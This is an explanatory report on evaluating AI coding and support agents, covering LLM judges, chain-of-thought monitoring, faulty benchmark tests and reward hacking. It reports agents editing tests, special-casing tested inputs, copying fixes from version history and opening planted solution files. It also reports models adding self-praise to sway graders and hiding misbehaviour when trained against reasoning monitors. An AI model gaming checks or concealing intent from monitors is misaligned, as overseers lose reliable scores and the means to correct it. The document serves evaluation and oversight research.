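A simulated support desk similar to the kettle example shows how much the tool record can add. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a script that handles each refund correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, and then refunding or escalating. A program then inserted single faults, such as a refund without the eligibility check. The resulting set had 100 correct records and 300 faulty ones, and in 200 of the faulty records the reply to the customer was identical to the correct one.

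The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that runs on one workstation. Given only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct records just as often, because they contained the same requests and replies. Given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct records.

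Seeing the steps did not make the judge check the reply. Another 50 records followed the procedure but ended with an invented promise, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge flagged nine of them, and eight of those contained the same sentence about a voucher. A judge prompt should therefore ask separately whether the record supports each statement in the reply, and the evaluator should still test whether the judge checks this. The judge also missed some of the faults in the steps when it saw every step but was told to grade only the reply.

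Mohammadi's planted faults were easier to catch than real ones. When a model ran the desk instead of the script, a rule-based check found 13 bad trials in 60, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the problem. The judge passed these trials even though the record showed no refund or escalation. These results come from one small model and one simulated desk, so the exact rates won't carry over to other judges.

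A judge can also inspect the end state. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 records of agents that did web research, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final environment and gave the judge tools to examine it. The judge could search the web when grading the research tasks.

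With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 59.0% to 72.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5% to 77.3%. DeepSeek with tools slightly outscored the best judge without them, Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1%. The gains were smallest on database tasks, at 1.8 and 6.4 points, and largest on slide presentations, at 31.2 and 24.8 points. One possible reason is that the record of a database task already contains query results, while a log of clicks shows little of how a slide looks. The tools also gave the judges more steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra effort.

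In the kettle case, a fixed query can fetch the refund row, so the judge doesn't need tools to search for it. The evaluator can paste the result into the prompt or have a program grade that part without the judge. Tools are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look up.

A judge doesn't need to see everything. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests on written answers, the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall that the full source gave. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. A reference answer can also mislead the judge. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided, although references helped on questions with a single right answer. A reference patch might likewise bias a judge against a different but correct repair. Because none of these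 experiments involved grading agents, they are only a reason to test the prompt with and without the reference patch.

### What the reasoning can reveal

The outcome and the tool record do not contain the agent's reasons. Suppose the coding agent writes in its chain of thought, "The test only tries an empty string, so I'll return None whenever parsing fails." The patch passes that test, and the existing suite might not cover malformed dates. But the bug report asked for no other change in behaviour, and the function now returns None for "2026-13-45", where it used to raise an error. An evaluator who reads this reasoning would know to try a malformed date.

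OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much an agent's chain of thought helps a monitor, a second model that tries to detect things like cheating on a task or relying on a planted hint. It uses 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. The method did poorly on a task about sycophancy, where the aim was to detect reasoning about pleasing the user. OpenAI later released datasets and code from this work, and added results for four models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, to their system cards.

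*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. Training may reward a model for keeping things such as an intent to misbehave out of its outputs, but its reasoning may still contain them.

These results are compatible with *Gaming the Judge* because the two projects used reasoning as evidence of different things. OpenAI's monitors looked for signs of misbehaviour in reasoning that the models had written themselves. The web judges had to decide whether a task had succeeded, and another model had rewritten the reasoning to impress them. An evaluator should therefore treat an admission such as "I'll skip the identity check" as a good reason to search the record. A boast such as "I have verified the customer" adds nothing, because the record is better evidence of whether the check happened.

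### Verdict first, explanation second

A judge can use the agent's reasoning in three stages without letting it decide the grade. The judge first gives a verdict based on the outcome and the tool record, and the evaluator saves that verdict. The judge then checks the closing message and finally reads the chain of thought.

| Stage | The judge receives | For the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The request, the relevant policy, the tool record and the end state | Is there one refund of $80 to the original card, with the identity and warehouse checks before it? The answer is pass, fail or undetermined, and cites the entries that support it. |
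| Report check | All of the above and the closing message | Does the evidence support each thing the agent told the customer? |
| Diagnosis | All of the above and the chain of thought | Why did the agent act as it did, and does anything in its reasoning call for another check? |

Each stage should be a separate call to the model, so that text from a later stage can't influence an earlier answer. The diagnosis may reopen the verdict, but only with evidence from outside the explanation. In the date parser example, the evaluator runs the function on "2026-13-45", compares the result with the old behaviour, and fails the patch on that result, not on the thought about returning None.

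The same rule can help a judge pass some successful trials that it would miss without the agent's reasoning. Suppose the support agent looked up a second order before paying, and the judge can't tell why, so it answers "undetermined". In its chain of thought, the agent explains that the customer had given an old order number. The judge can then check whether both orders belong to the same customer and, if they do, pass the trial on that evidence.

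The agent's words can also get into the tool record. A coding agent writes code comments and commit messages, and it can run a command that prints "all tests passed" without running any tests. A support agent can add "identity verified" to a ticket. The evaluator should mark such text as the agent's own, and take test results from the test runner and identity checks from the identity tool's log.

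The studies above support parts of this procedure, but none of them tests the full sequence of stages. A team can test it by grading the same trials with one combined prompt and with the separate stages, then comparing both sets of verdicts with human labels. The comparison should include successful trials, because a judge that had only become stricter would seem more accurate if it were tested only on failures.

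### When the score trains the model

What a judge sees matters more when the agent acts on the judge's verdict. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without any feedback, the share was 87%. In a less extreme follow-up, the judge saw the user's request and lacked only the constraints, but its feedback was nearly as harmful.

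Reinforcement learning can make that harm permanent rather than limited to one answer, because it changes the model to produce more of whatever scored well. If the grader gives credit for a persuasive explanation, the model can raise its score by improving its explanations without improving its work. Yang and colleagues cite two cases. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate software environments, learned to add assurances of success to the tool results it predicted, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant called SALMON began adding claims that its own answers were helpful or perfect, and its developers responded with a principle against judging its own performance. Persuasive text does not sway every grader. In another test they cite, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged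 by a version of GPT-4.

Penalising bad reasoning creates a different problem. *Gaming the Judge* cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that models can hide misbehaviour when they are trained against a monitor of their chain of thought. The model may stop writing that it intends to cheat but still cheat, so the evaluator loses the evidence that made the reasoning worth reading. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where training should not punish a model for what it thinks.

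Keeping graders away from the reasoning has proved difficult. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given some of its automated graders access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It found the error with a new system that scans training runs for such access. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

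OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores its graders gave, and its measure of how well monitors can read the models stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that reviewed a draft, mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. A rare effect is still possible. If a model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it, and OpenAI's two measurements might not change. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

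A developer can reduce this risk by having a program strip the chain of thought from every grader's input and checking the logs to confirm it did. Redwood warns that this may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Training on outputs alone can also change how a model reasons, and newer models trained on older models' outputs may pick up uninformative reasoning from them.

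## Writing tests that tell correct code from incorrect code

Most coding benchmarks grade an agent only by running its code, so nothing it writes in its reasoning or closing message can change the score. The difficulty is then in writing the tests, because a pass shows only that the patch does what the tests check.

### How a benchmark runs a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that the project has since resolved, and from the *pull request* that resolved it, meaning the code change that the maintainers reviewed and merged. The agent gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Once the agent has finished, the benchmark's software grades the patch in five steps:

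1. It opens a clean copy of the repository, in an environment built for that task, and applies the agent's patch.
2. It adds the test files from the original pull request.
3. It runs the *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the original fix.
4. It runs the *pass-to-pass* tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass, to make sure that the patch broke nothing else.
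5. It reads the results from the test log, and passes the patch only if every test on the task's list passed.

The software itself can produce a wrong verdict. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Some tests need network access, for example, and would fail a correct patch on a machine without it. Step 5 has caused errors too. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's log reader misread test entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. After they repaired the reader, 79 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified failed.

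An evaluator can catch many such faults by running the original fix through all five steps before grading any agent. Repeating the run also exposes *flaky* tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code.

### Weak tests and narrow tests

The date parser from the earlier example might look like this before the repair:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
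    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

An empty string has no three parts to unpack, so the function crashes. According to the bug report, it should return None in that case and otherwise behave as before. Suppose the maintainer's own fix adds a small helper function, `is_empty`, and returns None when the helper finds an empty string. Here are three ways to test a patch:

```python
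# Weak: passes if nothing crashes
def test_weak():
    parse_date("")

# Narrow: needs a helper that the bug report never mentions
def test_narrow():
    from dates import is_empty
    assert is_empty("")
    assert parse_date("") is None

# Behavioural: checks what the bug report asks for
def test_empty():
    assert parse_date("") is None

def test_valid():
    assert parse_date("2026-03-14") == date(2026, 3, 14)

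def test_impossible():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_date("2026-13-45")
```

The table gives the results for four candidate patches.

| Patch | Correct? | Weak test | Narrow test | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The maintainer's fix, with `is_empty` | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B. Checks for `""` inside `parse_date`, with no helper | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
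| C. Returns today's date for an empty string | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| D. Returns None whenever parsing fails | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The weak test passes both wrong patches. The narrow test fails patch B, which does everything the user asked for. It also fails patch D, but for an irrelevant reason. Patch D would have passed despite its fault if the agent had happened to add a function called `is_empty`. Among the behavioural tests, only `test_impossible` catches patch D. That test also passes on the old code, so an evaluator who wrote only fail-to-pass tests would have missed the fault.

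The weak test, the narrow test and `test_empty` all fail on the old code and pass on the maintainer's fix, so all three would qualify as fail-to-pass tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this change of result shows only that a test can distinguish those two versions of the program. It doesn't show what result the test will give on anyone else's patch.

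### How many benchmark tasks have faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company re-examined that set in February 2026. It ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and audited the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any issue they raised.

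The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI summarises these as tests that reject correct solutions, although its breakdown also includes miscellaneous problems. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were narrow in the same way as `test_narrow`. One task asked for a diagram tool to show type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The original pull request for one such task fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

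OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty tasks in the audit still make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is the minimum for the overall share. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, and noted that the result depends on how strictly the assessor judges. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an engineer who knew the project would have guessed an unstated requirement.

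Narrow tests distort results more when a model has seen the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's chain of thought mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which it had. An equally good solution without that parameter would have failed, so on tasks like this the benchmark partly measures whether a model remembers the original fix.

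OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody checked the other 445 tasks as closely, so these counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

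OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, shown here with examples from the date parser.

| Fault | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The test imports `is_empty` | Rejects correct patches |
| Underspecified task | The test expects None for a string of spaces, which the bug report doesn't mention | Rejects correct patches |
| Low-coverage tests | The test checks only that nothing crashes | Accepts wrong patches |
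| Misleading task | The bug report asks for an error, but the test expects None | Rejects patches that follow the instructions |

The engineers and the investigating agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Agents can pass broken tasks like these because the tests are too easy, and they can pass other broken tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests require. This may be how leading models scored 80.3% on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks are broken.

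### What the two errors do to a score

False passes and false failures push a score in opposite directions, but they rarely cancel out. If an agent truly solves a share p of the tasks, and the tests accept a share a of wrong patches and reject a share b of correct ones, its score will be

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, has published estimates of how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model independently judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. At those rates, an agent that solves 60% of the tasks would score about 49%, and a perfect agent would score 76%.

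Leading models have scored higher than 76%, so the 24% probably doesn't hold for every model on the full set. The sample was small, the judge may have been too generous, and Datacurve has a commercial interest in the comparison, where its own benchmark had error rates of 1.1% or less. The formula still shows why rankings can be misleading. If one agent tends to write patches that resemble the original fixes, its b is lower, and it can outscore an agent that solves more tasks but writes different fixes.

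### Why tests from one pull request are poor general tests

The maintainer did nothing wrong in writing `test_narrow`, which was meant to stop this bug from returning to this code, and the code contained `is_empty`. A project's tests can use the names and messages in the change they accompany because the same person usually writes both.

Tests written for a pull request can also be weak without causing problems, because a maintainer reads the code and would notice at once if it returned today's date for an empty string. Nobody needs a test for mistakes that the patch didn't make. A benchmark has no such review, so its tests must catch every mistake that any agent might make.

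The task description causes trouble for a similar reason. OpenAI notes that maintainers and contributors often settle the details in a long discussion, and the merged code reflects what they agreed. The agent sees only the report that started the discussion. To compensate, SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements and interfaces to the task descriptions. This can make a task fairer, but Wu and colleagues point out that it also changes the task, since working from a full specification differs from working from a user's complaint. OpenAI's audit suggests that the additions were often incomplete too.

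### Trying the tests on known solutions

The easiest way to check a set of tests is to run them on patches already known to be correct or incorrect. Anthropic recommends creating a reference solution for each task, a known working output that should pass every grader. If the reference solution fails, either the task is impossible or the grading is broken.

A reference solution can't show that a test is too narrow, because the test's author had that solution in mind. The evaluator also needs a correct solution from someone who has read only the task description. Patch B serves this purpose for the date parser. Such alternatives are common. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which had different code from the developer's patch, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program.

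The evaluator then needs patches that should fail. The obvious one is an empty patch, which leaves the code unchanged and also catches tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Patches C and D represent more plausible mistakes. Failed patches from earlier agents are even better, because they include mistakes that the evaluator would not have thought of.

Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that grades model-written tests using 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. Its results show that telling correct patches from incorrect ones is much harder than telling the old code from the fix. The best configuration's tests failed on the old code and passed on the original fix in 59.29% of tasks, but also sorted every sampled candidate correctly in only 9.21%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since one mistake among many candidates is enough to fail. The "correct" labels also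 come from the original benchmarks' tests, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

### Running more of the project's own tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something elsewhere in the project. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They ignored tests of coding style and, to rule out flaky tests, reran any test that gave different results for the original fix and the agent's patch.

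Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. In one Django task, the agent had to restore an old format for encoding session data. Its patch passed the selected tests but failed another test file because the project's existing decoder couldn't read the result. The three agents' scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points. These tests already existed, so using them required only extra computing time.

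### Generating new tests

Existing tests can't cover cases nobody thought of. UTBoost has GPT-4o read the task and the project's code and write more tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. It then runs these tests on the original fix and each agent's patch, and two of the researchers examine every case where the results differ.

One case it found involves seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in two columns, x and y. In the original test, both columns had missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when a value was missing from x alone.

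The new tests revealed gaps in the original tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent-written patches that had passed the original tests on those tasks, 92 failed the new ones. On 23 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks, 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Including those passed because of log reader errors, UTBoost found 345 wrong patches that had passed the two benchmarks.

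An evaluator shouldn't rely on tests that the agent wrote for itself. If the agent misread the bug report, its tests will probably contain the same misreading. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which patches had to pass model-written tests before being run on the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches that passed the model-written tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the hidden ones. When the models revised their patches using the results of the model-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of them that failed the hidden tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o. These models are old, but evaluators still have the same reason to keep some tests hidden until the end.

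### Comparing a patch with the original fix

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which does this with the agent's patch and the original fix. It finds functions that use the changed code, then has a model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unstable results.

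PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The projects' own tests had missed 215 of these. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates in a certain mode. The agent's patch removed the error by switching off the check in that mode, so the library would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

But a patch can differ from the original fix without being wrong. When the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In the date parser, for example, a version of patch B that begins with `if not text` also returns None when given None instead of a string, while the maintainer's fix crashes as before. A strict reading of the bug report rules this out, because everything except the empty string should behave as it did, but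 a maintainer might still consider the change harmless or even welcome it.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the 22 clear errors that about 11% of all 877 patches are incorrect. They applied the sample's error rate to all 260 differing patches and added the 23 that had failed only the projects' own tests. If the 51 uncertain patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from vague task descriptions, and more testing would not narrow it.

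### Planting mistakes on purpose

Programmers often judge tests by *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage can reveal code that no test reaches, but it doesn't show whether the tests check the results. For example, `test_weak` runs every line that patch C adds for the empty string, but patch C still passes.

*Mutation testing* measures this directly. The evaluator makes copies of the correct program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on each one. If a mutant passes, the tests are missing a check for its fault. Patches C and D could both be mutants of the maintainer's fix, and a third might return an empty string instead of None.

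*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to SWE-bench Verified. A model first wrote tests for each task, including tests for lines near the fix that no earlier test had reached. It then wrote mutants, which were faulty versions of the original fix that still passed the benchmark's tests. The model also wrote more tests to catch the mutants that its first tests missed. Three models voted on whether each mutant was faulty. If a harmless variant failed a test, the model loosened that test.

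The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The initial new tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding the coverage step raised that to 198 tasks, and adding the mutants raised it to 251, so the mutants contributed far more than the extra coverage. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so a benchmark that is hard for agents can evidently still have weak tests.

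Some of those rejections may be mistakes. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that depended on details of the original fix. They corrected those tests before reporting the main result. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Most contained faulty logic or an incomplete fix, but they don't report how many rejected patches were acceptable alternatives.

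The paper's leading example is open to dispute. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches fail the new test because, unlike the original fix, they don't convert non-text passwords, such as numbers, to text. The paper's summary of the task doesn't mention such passwords, so the new test might be checking a requirement or just a detail of the original code.

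### How many verdicts changed

| Method | Patches that had passed | Verdicts changed or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 from three agents | 68 failed (7.8%) |
| Differential testing (Wang and colleagues) | The same 877 | 260 behaved differently (29.6%); of 77 examined, 22 were wrong |
| New tests (UTBoost) | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 failed (15.8%) |
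| New tests and mutants (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 failed (19.8%) |
| UTBoost's tests on the SWE-ABS patches | The same 11,041 | 105 failed (1.0%) |

All of these patches come from SWE-bench Verified, but the percentages have different denominators. UTBoost's 15.8% covers only tasks where it had found the tests to be weak, which is why its rate on the full set is so much lower. On the evidence so far, between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were probably wrong. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how a reviewer would treat the unclear cases.

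Because a patch must pass every test, adding tests can catch more incorrect patches but can't make the evaluator accept a correct patch it already rejects. To stop rejecting patch B, the evaluator has to loosen `test_narrow`, delete it, or mention `is_empty` in the task description. A team that only adds tests will reject more and more correct work unless it checks each new test against a variety of correct patches.

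Someone should also read a sample of the new failures before changing the scores. Wu and colleagues describe an older study of Java repairs in which automatically generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and that the tests had flagged the other six patches by mistake.

### Outcome validity and task validity

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, separates two conditions a benchmark must meet. *Outcome validity* means the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

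`test_weak` breaks outcome validity because patch C passes without completing the task. Task validity fails if the agent can find the maintainer's fix in the repository's history, since it can then pass without being able to repair the bug. It also fails if the environment lacks a package the agent needs, because even a capable agent will then fail. A narrow test breaks outcome validity if the task is to return None for an empty string, because the test wrongly rejects patch B. If the task also includes creating a function called `is_empty`, rejecting patch B is correct, but the test breaks task validity because no agent could have known about that requirement.

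For code, the checklist recommends having people verify the tests and having developers measure the tests' quality, for instance by coverage. If a grader compares a program with a correct one on random inputs, the inputs must be able to reveal a fault. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, returns zero for every negative number, so a test that uses only negative numbers would pass a program that always returns zero. For the tasks themselves, the checklist recommends stating tool versions, clearing old files between trials, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and providing an automatic solver that proves each task is possible.

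Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven. In KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, poorly chosen random inputs inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

### Low scores need checking too

A surprisingly low score can also come from the grader. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, and its corrected score was 95%. An Anthropic researcher found that the first score was low partly because the grader rejected a rounded answer. The researcher also found that some task descriptions were ambiguous and that some tasks involved chance, so no agent could have reproduced their expected results exactly.

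Anthropic doesn't report how much of that 53-point rise came from fixing these faults and how much from the less restrictive agent software, so the 42% score can't be blamed on the grader alone. The score was still a poor measure of what the model could do. A team that trusted it might have rejected the model or spent months trying to improve it.

Anthropic describes another faulty grader, which METR found in its own tests of how long a task AI agents can complete. In some tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. As a result, models that followed the instructions and stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored them and kept going did better.

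Anthropic advises reading the transcripts of failed trials and asking whether each failure seems fair. Tasks that no agent ever solves are a good place to start. Anthropic's guide describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which a task asked for a script without saying where to put it, but the tests looked for it in one particular place. This fault is easy to see from the transcripts, and stating the location in the task fixes it. For a numerical answer, the evaluator can state the required precision and accept any value within it. If the result depends on chance, the evaluator can run the reference solution many times to find what range of answers to accept.

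## Preventing an agent from passing tests without doing the task

A good test can still give a misleading pass if the agent can edit it, read it, or find the answer elsewhere. Here, *reward hacking* means getting a real pass from the grader without doing the task. An honest attempt that produces a wrong patch but passes a weak test is a different problem, because better tests would fix it.

Reward hacking of tests takes three main forms. The agent can change the tests so that they accept whatever it wrote. It can also write code that handles only the tested cases. Suppose the maintainer also wants the date parser to accept dates like "14 March 2026", and the only test uses that date. Code that recognises that one string will pass but fail on every other date in the new format. Finally, the agent can find the answer in leftover files, such as a version history that contains the maintainer's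 fix.

### How often passing runs break the rules

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had model judges audit 3,810 passing runs. They call a pass *unearned* if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to measure. It counts as a *violation* only if the record also shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this was relevant to the grade. For example, one pass was unearned because the agent wrote seven requested tests in a new file when the rubric required an existing one, but nothing suggested that the agent had cheated.

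On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose steeply and then fell.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the recent drop came from agents no longer looking up the fix in the version history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better behaviour, because the runs differed in whether the agent could access the history or the internet. A model that stops copying a fix may fail the task instead, which removes that run from the count, but this explains little of the drop for the Claude models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. The labels are less certain, since two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand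 and agreed on 31. The judges matched them on all 31, but those were presumably the clearer cases.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found low cheating rates for some new models. In its software tasks, the version history contains the fix, and an agent cheats if it looks for it there. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, while Kimi K3 did on 53% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 68%. But Astra cheated in 90% of trials on mathematical research, where the environment contained a planted proof. A model that doesn't cheat on software tasks may therefore still take shortcuts in other kinds of work.

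### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Audits like these depend on someone's judgment of each run. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reduces that dependence by making the tests contradict the written specification, so that any pass implies a violation. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. A model altered the tests in two ways. In the *one-off* version, one test requires a wrong value, such as 15 March for the text "2026-03-14". In the *conflicting* version, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different result from the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

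The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. They were told to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The cheating rate is the pass rate, so the ideal score is 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code for the tested cases or made the program behave differently under test.

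The instructions also affected how often agents passed tests without doing the task. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's rate was as high as 92% with looser prompts and 1% with the strict one. The strict prompt helped less on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the run by flagging the task for a human worked better there. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

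Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, although agents could still read them and write code to fit. The few passes with hidden tests mostly came from code general enough to pass unexpected tests, so even on ImpossibleBench a pass isn't perfect proof of cheating.

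Newer models also pass impossible tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on 100 ImpossibleBench samples each, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of them. This doesn't establish that they are worse than GPT-5, because the rate depends heavily on the prompt and on access to the tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a secondhand summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the company's own set of impossible coding tasks, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

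Phan and colleagues object that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to make repairs and disclose them. An agent that changes the expected date back to 14 March and says so has broken the rule against editing tests, but it hasn't deceived anyone. ImpossibleBench counts it the same as an agent that writes code for the wrong date without saying so. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents follow the specification and the rules better than it measures whether they are honest.

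### Telling the agent not to cheat

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark keeps the tasks solvable but gives the agent a chance to cheat. They placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests in each of 89 command-line tasks, and installed a program that logs any access to those files. They then varied one instruction, and the table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

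| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
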